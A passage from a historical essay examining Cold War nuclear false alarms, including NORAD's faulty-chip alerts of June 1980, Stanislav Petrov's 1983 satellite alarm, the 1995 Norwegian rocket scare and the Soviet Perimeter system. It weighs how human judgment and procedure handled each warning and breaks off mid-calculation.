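The screens in the war room and at SAC showed different data. Shortly after the display conference began, the war room's screen showed 220 ICBMs, all supposedly already landed. Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a plausible attack, and the posts were receiving very different numbers.

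NORAD's staff could not see the problem on their own screens because their data bypassed the faulty equipment. They also had no display of what NORAD was sending to everyone else.

The command aircraft at Andrews taxied into position for takeoff, according to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon. By then the SLBMs had disappeared from the war room's screens, and the senior watch officer told the crew to hold. The Pacific Command's aircraft took off because the war room had called a threat assessment conference. NORAD had assessed the data as false 11 minutes earlier, but the aircraft stayed in the air for several hours.

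### The 3 a.m. call to Brzezinski

Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, tells a well-known story about these alarms in his memoirs. In his retelling, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked for confirmation and asked whether SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back with a figure of 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was about a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that no other warning system had detected a launch.

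The National Security Archive originally dated this call to November 1979, and Gates's explanation that an exercise tape was loaded by mistake does fit that alarm. Most of the other details fit June 3 better. That alarm began at 2:25 a.m., the reported numbers are close to the 220 and 2,020 missiles shown on the screens, and SAC's crews did start their engines. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates the call to June 3.

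Records the National Security Archive released in 2020 show that Odom was listening that night. "I monitored the call last night – eerie," he wrote. The records support the story's setting but not the conversation itself. The fact sheet Brzezinski sent out two days later does not mention a call to him, although a short summary of military actions might well have left it out.

The timing makes it harder to accept that Brzezinski was a minute from waking the president. If Odom joined when the threat assessment conference began, as he had in March, he had only about five minutes before NORAD's formal "no." Three quick calls would fit into that time, but NORAD had already assessed the information as false by the end of it. Odom could have repeated the numbers to Brzezinski before hearing that assessment. Brzezinski may well have received a frightening call on June 3, but the claim about waking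 the president rests on Gates's account of what Brzezinski told him.

### The repeat on June 6 and the faulty chip

NORAD then tried to reproduce the error by running its computers in the same configuration. On the afternoon of June 6, the false numbers came back. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, the war room's showed 6 missiles and the alternate war room's showed 2,020.

Two minutes later SAC again sounded the alarm that sent its crews to start their engines, and the war room convened a display conference. NORAD reported "no" confidence after three and a half minutes, and the conference ended half a minute later. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, confirms that the conference never reached the threat assessment level. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists June 6 among the threat assessment conferences, apparently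 by mistake. False numbers kept appearing for about ten minutes after the conference ended, and SAC kept its alert going until minute 17.

Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in a communications multiplexer, the device that put NORAD's warning data into messages for the other posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously to check that the lines were open. Each had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, which turned 000 into 002 or 200 and could turn 0000 into 2020.

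The format of the line test made a small fault much more dangerous. The test message was an attack report filled with zeros, so almost any wrong digit turned it into a warning of an attack. In an ordinary test phrase, a wrong character would have produced only a misspelling.

The chip does not explain all the false missile counts. On May 28 SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while the alternate war room's showed 9,000. Replacing zeros with random 2s could not produce 9,000, or the 6 missiles shown on June 6. Four laboratories and contractors examined the tarnish on the chip's pins and concluded that the tarnish was not the cause. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not reproduce the suspected circuit's failure in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

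### Whether the human safeguards worked

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the alarms of June 3 and 6 had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. The machines had produced false information, but "the human part correctly evaluated it and prevented any irrevocable reaction." They considered it prudent to start the bombers' engines, because bombers have only a few minutes to escape an attack and senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before any left on a nuclear mission.

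Brown also credited what he called the human safeguards, but he told Carter in the Department of Defense memo that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computer system. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one.

Critics of the senators' verdict argue that procedure kept the alarm going long after the operators knew it was false. By 2:28, NORAD had reported that no sensor had detected a launch. The war room still convened a display conference at 2:39 and raised it to a threat assessment conference at 2:49. According to Budura, the false numbers had already stopped appearing at about 2:43.

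According to the senators, the duty officer used the higher conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Critics find this too generous, since nobody has explained why the officer could not have ended it at the lower level. The higher conference also caused the Pacific Command's aircraft to take off.

SAC's behavior on June 6 is even harder to defend. Its officers already knew that NORAD's messages could contain false numbers, and after June 3 the posts had set up a continuous telephone connection to catch such errors. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft anyway and continued the alert for 13 minutes after the conference had ended. The rule required the duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack, without first checking whether it was believable.

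The critics' main point is that a missile-warning checklist gives an officer steps to follow when missiles appear on the screen, but little help when the officer suspects that the screen is wrong. Few people will invent a new procedure in the middle of a possible nuclear attack. The officers could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, yet much of their response still depended on the random numbers.

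Hart and Goldwater noticed part of this problem. They described "an air of confusion" after the posts had decided that the data were wrong. They asked whether any set of checklists could cover every situation and whether training gave controllers the right balance between following a checklist and using their own judgment, but they left both questions open.

But their main worry about the confusion was that officers busy tracing bad data might mishandle a real attack that followed it. That worry is reasonable, but it also gives officers a reason to distrust their own conclusion that an alarm is false, since an enemy might have planted the bad data.

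The senators are right that nobody came close to launching a weapon, but the critics are also right that recognizing a false alarm did not end it. The delay could matter a great deal if the president were waiting for an answer. NORAD's formal "no" on June 3 came 29 minutes after the first false missiles appeared, about when the first warheads would have been landing in a real ICBM attack.

Human judgment worked partly because the people had good evidence. The sensors showed no attack in either case. The simulated attack in November was otherwise plausible, but in June the numbers on the screens were also inconsistent with each other. Without direct lines from the satellites and some of the radars, SAC and the war room would have had to choose between their screens and what NORAD told them by telephone.

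The National Security Archive summarizes an argument by the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan that officers might have been more nervous if a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of the false alarms. The Kuril Islands launches came less than three months before the June alarms. If the chip had failed on the evening of those launches, satellites would have detected real missiles while the screens showed false ones, which could have made the officers' choice harder.

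Sagan also thinks that officials might have launched bombers, or done something worse, if there had been a political crisis at the time. A bomber launch could have alarmed the Soviet Union. When reporters asked whether an American alert might set off a chain reaction through Soviet warning centers, an unnamed defense official could not assure them that it would not. "I hope they have as secure a system as we do," the official said. Three years later, the Soviet system produced a false alarm.

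### Repairs and remaining risks

NORAD and SAC changed their equipment and their rules. Hart and Goldwater, along with GAO, describe most of the changes, and Budura adds detail on the new rule for SAC.

| Change | Risk it addressed |
|---|---|
| A separate test center in Colorado Springs, at a cost of $16 million | Software tests feeding a simulated attack into the live system, as in November 1979 |
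| A line-test message that no longer looks like an attack report | A wrong digit in a routine test appearing as missiles |
| Error checks that follow each message through its preparation | Equipment changing a warning between NORAD's computers and the outgoing line |
| A display at NORAD of its outgoing messages, with an alarm when an attack warning goes out | NORAD not knowing what the other posts could see |
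| A continuous voice line between the posts | Officers losing time before they learn that their screens disagree |
| A rule that SAC normally waits for NORAD's confidence in the warning or for direct sensor data | One unconfirmed display sending crews to their aircraft |

The test center might have prevented the November alarm if it had existed earlier. NORAD staff had asked for a separate test computer before then but were refused for lack of funds. The center would not necessarily have prevented the errors of March 1980, which began at a radar site and a satellite ground station, outside NORAD's computers.

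As a stopgap, NORAD also moved its warning work to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. This avoided the faulty equipment, but officers lost some of the displays they used to assess an attack in detail. The first software fix, installed after June 3 to catch false messages, had failed to stop the error of June 6.

GAO judged the November and June failures preventable and blamed them on faulty procedures and too few checks on outgoing messages. It considered them more serious than Senators Hart and Goldwater did, writing that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis." The senators wanted to exempt NORAD from government purchasing rules that treated warning computers the same way as payroll computers. GAO found no link between those rules and the false alarms. It blamed the wider delays in NORAD's computer program on divided management and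 an order to use standard military computers that were not good enough for the job.

None of the repairs could prevent ambiguous detections, such as a falling rocket body or a Soviet test with a wide threat fan. GAO accepted that such false launch reports could happen again. Odom drew a more radical conclusion from the June alarms. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he urged Brzezinski to support forces and command posts that could survive a large attack, so that a president could respond at a time of American choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD."

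Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the officers who decide whether an attack is happening separate from those who respond to it. SAC's new rule moved in that direction by making the bomber alert depend on NORAD's judgment or direct evidence from sensors. It also meant that bomber crews might start their engines later in a real attack, when a few minutes could decide whether they escaped.

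## The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

American officers recognized the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as false because their satellites and radars had detected nothing. The Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983, began with a satellite error. Shortly after midnight, the warning center at Serpukhov-15, south of Moscow, received a signal that a missile had been launched from the United States, followed within minutes by signals of four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, whom headlines later called the man who saved the world, reported that the alarm was false.

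Historians can check very little of this story against documents. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, found that documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are virtually nonexistent. Most of what is known about the night comes from interviews with Petrov and memoirs by other officers, published at least ten years later.

### Satellites that watched the edge of the Earth

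*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) estimates that the warning radars around the Soviet Union's borders gave its leaders at most 15 minutes' warning. A new satellite system called Oko ("Eye") might extend that to 30 minutes.

Soviet designers chose to have their warning satellites watch the edge of the Earth, whereas American ones look down on its whole face. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that a missile would stand out against the black of space once it had climbed five or ten miles. Sunlight reflected from clouds or snow would pass through a long stretch of air on its way to the satellite, and the air would absorb much of it. To get this view, the satellites followed long elliptical orbits that took them high over northern Europe, and they took turns watching the American missile fields. Podvig counts seven working satellites that September,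 while the earlier article by Forden and colleagues gives nine.

Oko had formally entered service only in December 1982, and the officers in charge of it knew its weaknesses. Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile and space defense troops, wrote that its performance left much to be desired, in memoirs collected with those of other officers in *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility") (Поздеев, 2019). From 35,000 to 40,000 kilometers away, the satellites had to detect a launch within two or three minutes, amid the bright lights of the United States at night and thousands of jets taking off on afterburner every day. Solar flares and the passage from sunlight into the Earth's shadow could also disturb the sensors. Chatham House, a London research institute, reports in a case study of the alarm that 12 Oko satellites had already failed.

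### Five launches in a few minutes

Petrov was a 44-year-old engineer. According to Votintsev, Petrov was deputy head of the department for the system's warning software, so he knew the program that produced the alarm. Chatham House reports that he was on shift only because a colleague was ill.

Petrov described the night in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch." The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest." A minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth, and the message changed from "launch" to "missile strike."

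According to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001), a reprint with added details from a Washington Post interview, Petrov and his staff were in shock for the first 15 seconds. Petrov said in an interview printed in the Sun Journal that his legs felt like cotton. He shouted into an intercom to get his staff back to their seats.

The crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction. Other operators, who could see the satellite's picture directly, told Petrov that they saw no missiles. He then telephoned his superiors and reported a malfunction, having decided less than five minutes after the alarm began. Another 23 minutes passed before he knew that he was right. The total of about 28 minutes is consistent with the flight time of an ICBM from the United States.

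Accounts differ on some details. The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* reports five launches after the first, which would make six. Chatham House writes that poor weather prevented a visual check, while Podvig writes that the operators looked and could not confirm a launch. The BBC reports that Petrov called "the Soviet army's headquarters," but Podvig's account suggests that he called the headquarters of the early-warning army, to which his center belonged.

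### How far the alarm traveled

Petrov's center was at the bottom of a long chain of command. Podvig reconstructs it from Russian histories and interviews.

| Level | Role in a warning |
|---|---|
| Serpukhov-15 | Processes the satellite data and assesses any alarm |
| Command post of the early-warning army | Receives satellite and radar warnings and adds its own assessment |
| Main command center of the Air Defense Forces | Passes warnings to the General Staff |
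| Central Command Post of the General Staff | Validates the warning and contacts the leaders |
| General Secretary, defense minister and chief of the General Staff | Confer and decide what to do |

Some warnings could go up the chain of command without anyone's approval. Votintsev describes a display panel called Krokus ("Crocus") that automatically showed warnings at the command posts of the high command and the armed services. He and two colleagues sketched a smaller version for the special suitcases of the country's leaders.

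Accounts conflict on whether the September alert reached Petrov's superiors automatically. The BBC and Forden write that Petrov decided not to pass it on. Podvig thinks the computer sent it, apparently all the way to the General Staff, before Petrov gave his assessment. Petrov's own account partly supports this, because it suggests that General Staff officers were calling him for more information.

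Three Soviet officers who dealt with the alarm also disagree with one another. Votintsev was the most senior. Nikolai Sobinov commanded Petrov's unit and reached the center after Petrov made his report. Yevgeny Gavrilin joined the inquiry on behalf of the Defense Ministry department that had ordered the system.

| Account | Date | What the system reported | How far the false warning went | Who led the inquiry |
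|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votintsev | July 1983 | A mass launch | Petrov kept it from the warning system's command post | Valentin Varennikov of the General Staff |
| Sobinov | Night of September 25 to 26 | Launches of single missiles | It reached that command post, and Petrov then reported it as false | A group from industry and the military |
| Gavrilin | Not given | A warning of the highest level of danger | It stayed inside the warning system | Vitaly Shabanov, a deputy defense minister |
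| Podvig | September 26 | Several missiles | It apparently reached the General Staff | A high-level commission |

Sobinov is probably the best witness to that night, since he went to the center at the time and his date agrees with Petrov's. Votintsev may have remembered the category of the alarm instead of the number of missiles. Podvig describes the system as sorting alarms into types such as a single target, a group of targets and a massive launch.

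Gavrilin's version is compatible with Sobinov's, because the command post that received the false report was part of the warning system. An unsigned list, *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, also reports that the satellite data reached that post but no false warning went to higher command posts. If so, the Krokus panels stayed dark, although General Staff officers could still have heard about the alarm by telephone.

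The evidence does not settle how far up the chain of command the alarm went. But if Sobinov or Podvig is right, Petrov could not have hidden it from everyone above him. He contributed an early and correct judgment that the alarm was false.

### Sunlight on high clouds

Forden and colleagues worked out where the sun and the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, were that night. The satellite was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometers up. Northern Europe lay in darkness below it, and the line between night and day ran across the North Pole. A straight line from the satellite to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American ICBM field, would have reached the sun if extended.

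The satellite was therefore pointed almost directly toward the sun, past the edge of the Earth. At this grazing angle, high clouds can reflect sunlight like a mirror instead of scattering it. Near the equinox, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up closely enough for this to happen.

The designers had expected the atmosphere to absorb stray sunlight, but high clouds sit above much of it, so more of the light they reflected would have reached the satellite. As different clouds reflected sunlight, the computer would have counted one launch after another.

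This explanation is a reconstruction, and Forden and colleagues describe the clouds over Malmstrom as a guess. Gavrilin, who remembered a slightly different cause, argued during the inquiry that the false alarm came as the satellite's field of view crossed the line between day and night. He compared the effect to driving out of a dim tunnel into daylight. His account also fits the geometry fairly well, since the satellite was looking across that line. Votintsev blamed software that was not ready for heightened solar activity. All three explanations involve unusual light and software that processed it incorrectly.

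Gavrilin wanted engineers to collect data on these crossings and adjust the software to allow for them. The Soviet Union also seems to have added a backup satellite the next year, in a fixed position over the eastern Atlantic. This satellite also detected infrared light, so it did not provide dual phenomenology. But it watched the missile fields from a very different angle, so reflected sunlight could not cause a false signal from both angles at once.

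### The inquiry and Petrov's later life

According to Gavrilin's account of the inquiry, the cause was hard to find because the fault had occurred in orbit and the investigators had little more than recordings of the satellite's data. Votintsev kept his part of the commission working for three days and nights with almost no sleep. He and his officers blamed the developers and the department that had ordered the system, while the developers blamed the crews. Gavrilin feared that the most persuasive speaker would win the argument and the real fault would remain.

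Petrov believed investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat. Sobinov disagreed, writing that Votintsev listened to the first report without reproach and later said Petrov had acted competently. Both could be right, since the developers had a motive to blame the crew even if its commanders defended it.

According to RFE/RL, Petrov's superiors first praised him and promised him a reward. He never received it and was reprimanded instead. Petrov told the BBC that the reprimand was for mistakes in the logbook. His superiors later reassigned him, and he retired early and had a nervous breakdown. *Nuclear Near Miss*, on Johnson's Russia List, quotes him as saying that he could not have been decorated because "someone would have had to take the rap."

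The story became public in the early 1990s, and Petrov received awards in the United States and Germany. In 2007 he visited a preserved American missile site, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. When a TIME reporter mentioned his heroism in 2015, he answered "Nonsense!" and said he had only been doing his job. Sobinov dismissed the publicity as political speculation meant to exaggerate a Russian threat. Petrov died in 2017.

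### Why Petrov doubted the alarm

Petrov gave several reasons for his judgment. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even though relations were so bad. He had often heard that an American first strike would be massive, and "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." He knew that the system was new and had flaws. The operators who looked for the missiles directly had not seen any, and radar had not detected any.

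Petrov was also suspicious because the alert looked too good. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer reported it, and he doubted that any target could pass them all under the conditions that night. An officer who didn't know the software might have found the alert's highest reliability rating convincing.

Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, shows how some of these reasons fit together:

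**Odds of attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (chance of seeing five missiles if there is an attack ÷ chance of seeing five missiles if there is not)**

The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000. If there is an attack, the chance that the screen shows just five missiles is 1 in 100, because a first strike would probably be much larger. If there is no attack, the chance of the same display is 1 in 1,000, or about one such false alarm every three years. Then:

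**1/10,000 × (1/100 ÷ 1/1,000) = 1/1,000**

The alarm makes an attack ten times as likely, but the odds of a real attack are still only about 1 in 1,000. Petrov's general doubts about a surprise attack affect the first number, his point about five missiles affects the second, and his distrust of the system affects the third.

Now suppose a serious crisis makes the chance of an attack that night 1 in 100. The same display then implies a 9 percent chance that the attack is real, which is too high for an officer to safely dismiss the warning. Petrov's argument therefore depended partly on his view that the tension of 1983 had not made an attack likely.

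Petrov told the BBC that the odds had been 50-50. To reach that figure under the same assumptions about the display, he would have needed to put the chance of war that night at about 1 in 11 before the siren sounded. He probably did not think war was that likely when he started his shift, so the figure may reflect how uncertain he felt more than how he weighed the evidence.

If operators watching the satellite's direct view would miss a real launch one time in five, seeing nothing would reduce the 9 percent chance to about 2 percent. If bad weather or poor light would have hidden the missiles anyway, seeing nothing would hardly change the estimate. The estimate therefore depends on whether Chatham House or Podvig is right about the visual check.

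The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence of a false alarm. Soviet radars could give at most 15 minutes' warning of a flight lasting about 30 minutes. Petrov decided within five minutes, when real missiles would still have been below the radars' horizon, so the radars would have shown nothing even if the attack had been real. About ten minutes later, they could have provided strong evidence that the alarm was false or shown that Petrov was wrong.

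### If the screen had shown hundreds of missiles

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm would not have applied if the computer had shown the hundreds of missiles he expected in a real attack. Suppose a real attack has a 9 in 10 chance of producing such a display, and a night without an attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance, which would mean one false display about every 27 years.

| Display | Chance of an attack, ordinary night | Chance of an attack, crisis |
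|---|---|---|
| Five missiles | 0.1 percent | 9 percent |
| Hundreds of missiles | 47 percent | 99 percent |

On an ordinary night, this reasoning would lead the officer to roughly the 50-50 odds that Petrov remembered, but in a crisis it would make the officer almost certain that a false alarm was a real attack. In September 1983, the size of the apparent raid was reassuring only because the false alarm happened to show few missiles.

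Forden thinks that if sunlight had produced hundreds of false launches, the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake. A display showing that many false launches is quite possible, as NORAD's simulated raid of November 1979 showed. The American officers checked that raid against satellite data, but Petrov could not have done the same because his warning came from a satellite. He would have needed a good direct view of the missile fields, or he would have had to wait ten minutes for the radars.

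### From alarm to launch order

Even if Petrov had confirmed the attack and everyone above him had agreed, the General Staff's duty officer would still have had to set up a conference call over a secure network called Kavkaz. The General Secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff probably all had to take part. Podvig considers it almost certain that the General Secretary, unlike an American president, could not order a launch alone.

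The leaders could then have sent what Podvig calls a preliminary command. In peacetime, Soviet nuclear forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until this command connected the necessary channels. Because the command did not launch anything, leaders might have sent it on fairly uncertain evidence.

The General Staff would then have waited for proof of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders would not have decided whether to launch until that proof arrived. Podvig cites an interview with Gennady Khromov, who had worked on Soviet nuclear planning, for the view that the leaders might have treated even a single nuclear explosion as an accident. Backup command posts and Perimeter, a system of command rockets, could pass on a launch order if the attack had destroyed the normal channels.

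Podvig gives several reasons for waiting for explosions before retaliating. In the late 1960s a government commission considered launch on warning and recommended riding out an attack instead. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, so many ICBMs would have survived. The radars were also too close to home to leave much time for a decision. Satellites could detect a launch earlier, but they did not help much because leaders who wanted a second kind of evidence would still have had to wait for the radars.

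In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing for what Podvig calls "launch from under attack." The term differs from the American "launch under attack" because the order would come after the first nuclear explosions, while other warheads were on their way. Soviet engineers hardened the missiles and their equipment so that crews could launch them after warheads had hit neighboring silos.

### Whether Petrov averted a war

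Writers who emphasize the danger, including Blair, point to Soviet alertness and the tension of 1983. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior intelligence, military and Politburo figures feared a Western first strike that year, to varying degrees. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, had told the KGB in 1981 that its main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear attack.

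Earlier that month, on September 1, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. According to Chatham House, ground controllers confused it with an American spy plane on radar. They did not reconsider when the fighter pilot reported flashing lights. The shootdown shows that Soviet officers could act on a wrong identification under pressure. It is weaker evidence about nuclear weapons, because launching them required the agreement of the country's leaders and several more steps.

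Some former officers also describe plans to launch before impact. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general, writes that both countries planned such strikes against a massive attack during the Cold War. He adds in *Stabilizing Decisions* (2015) that the Soviet Union never said it would rely mainly on riding out an attack. In his memoirs, Votintsev promises any aggressor an "oncoming or retaliatory" strike. In Soviet usage, an oncoming strike was launched before the enemy's warheads landed.

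General Ivan Yesin, who worked at the headquarters of the Soviet missile forces, described the time pressure in an interview for Flashback Television's *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse*. In exercises, senior leaders needed at least three or four minutes to decide. The new American Pershing II missiles, due in Europe later that year, could reach Moscow in six to eight minutes, which might leave the General Secretary about two minutes to decide. Missile officers worried most that he would take too long.

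This pressure does not prove that the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning, because its leaders would also have needed to hurry to send a preliminary command before a missile hit Moscow. Yesin thought that Soviet forces could still have retaliated from Asia after a late decision, though less effectively. During the NATO exercise Able Archer in November, the Soviet Union moved about half of its mobile medium-range Pioneer missile regiments into the field, instead of the usual tenth or less. Yesin said the move would help the regiments survive until the leaders decided. He also said that his headquarters did not expect an attack, unlike the Soviet forces he had served with in Cuba in 1962.

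Podvig's strongest evidence is how Soviet officers responded to other false warnings. In January 1978 a radar commander in the Far East ran a training program to impress a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command center, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army canceled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 the system registered the calibration track of an American missile as a real one. No one started the launch procedure in either case.

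Podvig also finds no evidence that the General Staff was considering action in September 1983. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," he told Korducki (2025) in an interview for *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. He thinks the leaders might, at most, have sent the preliminary command.

Podvig's case also has weaknesses. It relies heavily on interviews and on a book by Valery Yarynich about Soviet command and control, because the full procedures are not public. Podvig accepts that the Soviet system could technically have launched on warning, although he thinks doing so would have been extremely risky. The false alarms of 1978 and 1979 came in calmer years, so they are weaker evidence of what frightened leaders would have done in 1983.

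Dvorkin and Podvig disagree most clearly about whether the Soviet Union had enough time to launch before impact. If radars confirmed an ICBM attack 15 minutes before impact, and leaders took four minutes to decide and crews took three to launch, about eight minutes would remain to check the warning and send the orders. Launching in time seems possible under those conditions, though with little margin, but it would be hopeless against a missile that could reach Moscow in eight minutes. Earlier in his career, Podvig argued that the first Soviet warning radars probably served missile defense and not launch on warning.

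But their disagreement matters less for the alarm Petrov faced. Dvorkin writes that leaders would decide only after receiving radar data, and that no sensible leader would launch immediately in response to a few missiles. He does warn that nobody can guarantee a reasonable decision within minutes during a crisis. But even on his account, five launches reported by satellite alone should not have been enough for a Soviet attack. Petrov's call therefore probably did not prevent a nuclear war, although it may have prevented a preliminary command and a few dangerous minutes.

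Petrov thought another officer would have raised the alarm. He told the BBC that he was the only one in his team with a civilian education and that his colleagues "were taught to give and obey orders." Blair, who had met Petrov, also thought him less inclined than a typical officer to accept a computer's assessment as final. The BBC calls Petrov's decision a breach of his instructions, but Sobinov told Votintsev that Petrov and his crew had followed their instructions. Sobinov was responsible for the unit, so he had his own reason to say this.

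A mistake from the mid-1970s suggests that such skepticism was more common than Petrov believed. A technical fault sent about thirty command centers of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognized it as an error. A less skeptical officer at Serpukhov-15 might well have confirmed the alarm, but three higher command posts would still have had to believe it, and within about ten minutes their radars would have shown no missiles.

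## Russian and Chinese responses to the deadline

Unlike Petrov's alarm, the one on January 25, 1995, came from a real rocket. It was carrying scientific instruments from northern Norway, but to a Russian radar crew it looked like a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that the alarm had reached his command briefcase. Russia had inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter that could send a launch order after the country's leaders were dead, which gave them less reason to hurry. China, by contrast, has been moving toward retaliating within minutes rather than hours or days.

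### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

The rocket, a Black Brant XII, lifted off from the Andøya range at about 9:24 a.m. Moscow time. According to Podvig, it headed toward the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometers, which brought it into view of the early-warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula. A rocket that climbs that high stays up for about 20 minutes.

The radar crew saw what seemed to be a four-stage missile rising off the Norwegian coast. Its altitude and range closely matched those of the Trident II, an American submarine-launched ballistic missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). It was also much larger than any rocket previously launched from Andøya, so the crew could not easily recognize it as another research flight.

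Norway had sent a notice of the launch, including the sea areas where ships should watch for falling parts. Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar operators, and it may not have reached the early-warning command center either. He does not say which office failed to pass it on.

In the alarming version, Yeltsin, Defense Minister Pavel Grachev and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Kolesnikov, followed the rocket on the terminals in their command briefcases and judged the threat themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* adds that Russia's nuclear forces received a signal to raise their readiness. The Russians realized their mistake after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for ordering a response. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a former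 CIA official who called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age."

The eight minutes are plausible. The rocket would still have been climbing, but once its motors had burned out, the radar data would have been enough to calculate that it would land in the Arctic and not on Russia.

The evidence for the briefcases is weaker because it comes mainly from Yeltsin. He said he had used his for the first time, immediately contacted the Defense Ministry and the commanders he needed, and followed the missile's path from beginning to end. He also suggested that somebody had perhaps been testing Russia because the media kept calling its army weak. According to *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026), many Russians dismissed the announcement as bravado meant to distract them from the war in Chechnya.

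Podvig doubts that anyone activated the briefcases that day. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed it, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. That evidence is thin, since it comes from a message Blair sent Podvig in 2014. But other official information about the launch was also unreliable. The news agency Interfax, citing the Defense Ministry, first reported that missile defenses had shot the rocket down. Russia had no missile defenses in the region, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

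Podvig's doubts are more convincing than Yeltsin's account, although they don't disprove it. Both versions include a radar alarm, and Podvig accepts that news of the launch reached some command center in Moscow. The two versions differ on whether the president had to make a decision.

Even if he did, Podvig argues, Yeltsin and the military leaders could at most have sent the preliminary command, which connects the launch channels without launching anything. There is no account of them sending it. The signal to raise readiness, if there was one, was probably a lesser step, because the General Staff can likely raise the forces' readiness before the leaders send any command.

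The Nuclear Museum notes that Russian satellites still watched for American ICBMs around the clock, so Yeltsin could probably also see that no full-scale attack was under way. If the satellites watched only the American missile fields, as those of 1983 did, they could not have identified the rocket itself. Petrov's argument that nobody starts a war with five missiles applies even more strongly to one. A larger attack would have needed many more launches, and the satellites had detected none. This counts against the usual objection to Petrov's argument, which is that a single warhead exploding high above Russia might blind its radars before a larger attack.

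Two years later, Defense Minister Igor Rodionov warned Yeltsin that the early-warning system and the command bunkers were falling apart. He may have been asking for money, but the decay was a real reason to worry about future alarms. It does not explain this alarm, because the radar worked and the problem was a missing notification. Norway changed its notification procedures afterward.

### How Perimeter would send a launch order

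Soviet leaders who planned to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating had to accept that the first explosion might kill them. Perimeter was meant to ensure that some surviving missiles would still receive an order. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, dates its entry into service to 1985 and places it in a bunker under the Ural Mountains with three duty officers. Together with Podvig's account, this gives the following sequence:

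1. The leaders receive a warning and send the preliminary command, which also authorizes a reserve command post to order a launch if certain conditions are met.
2. Sensors detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory from ground tremors, flashes of light and sudden rises in air pressure.
3. The reserve post establishes that the country's leaders and the General Staff's central command post are gone.
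4. The reserve post issues a launch order.
5. Command missiles take off and broadcast the order directly to the ICBM silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

The fourth step is the least understood. Podvig writes that nobody outside the system knows how much freedom the officers at the reserve post would have had. In the version often called the Dead Hand, the order would go out automatically once the other conditions were met, perhaps without any human involvement.

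Soviet documents from the 1980s show that officials discussed an automatic mode. They considered turning it on during a "threatening period" and telling the adversary they had done so, presumably to discourage a strike on the leadership. Too few Soviet leaders supported the idea, and according to Podvig the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before ordering a launch.

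That person's role could have been very small if the officers had orders to launch whenever the conditions were met. But if they could refuse, a few people in a bunker, cut off from their superiors, would have been deciding whether to retaliate for a country that might already be destroyed. Podvig's account also leaves open how many explosions would have counted as an attack, how long the reserve post would have waited to hear from Moscow, and how far the present Russian system differs from the Soviet one.

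### Whether assured retaliation lets leaders wait

Perimeter's defenders argue that it made a hasty launch less likely. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which two Russians, Valery Yarynich and a man named Zheleznyakov, say the Soviets built the system partly to deter themselves. Zheleznyakov said the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads." In their account, a leader who knew that retaliation was certain would not need to launch on an uncertain warning.

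A simple calculation shows why this could work. Launching at once makes sense to a leader only if:

**p × (1 − s) × V > (1 − p) × C**

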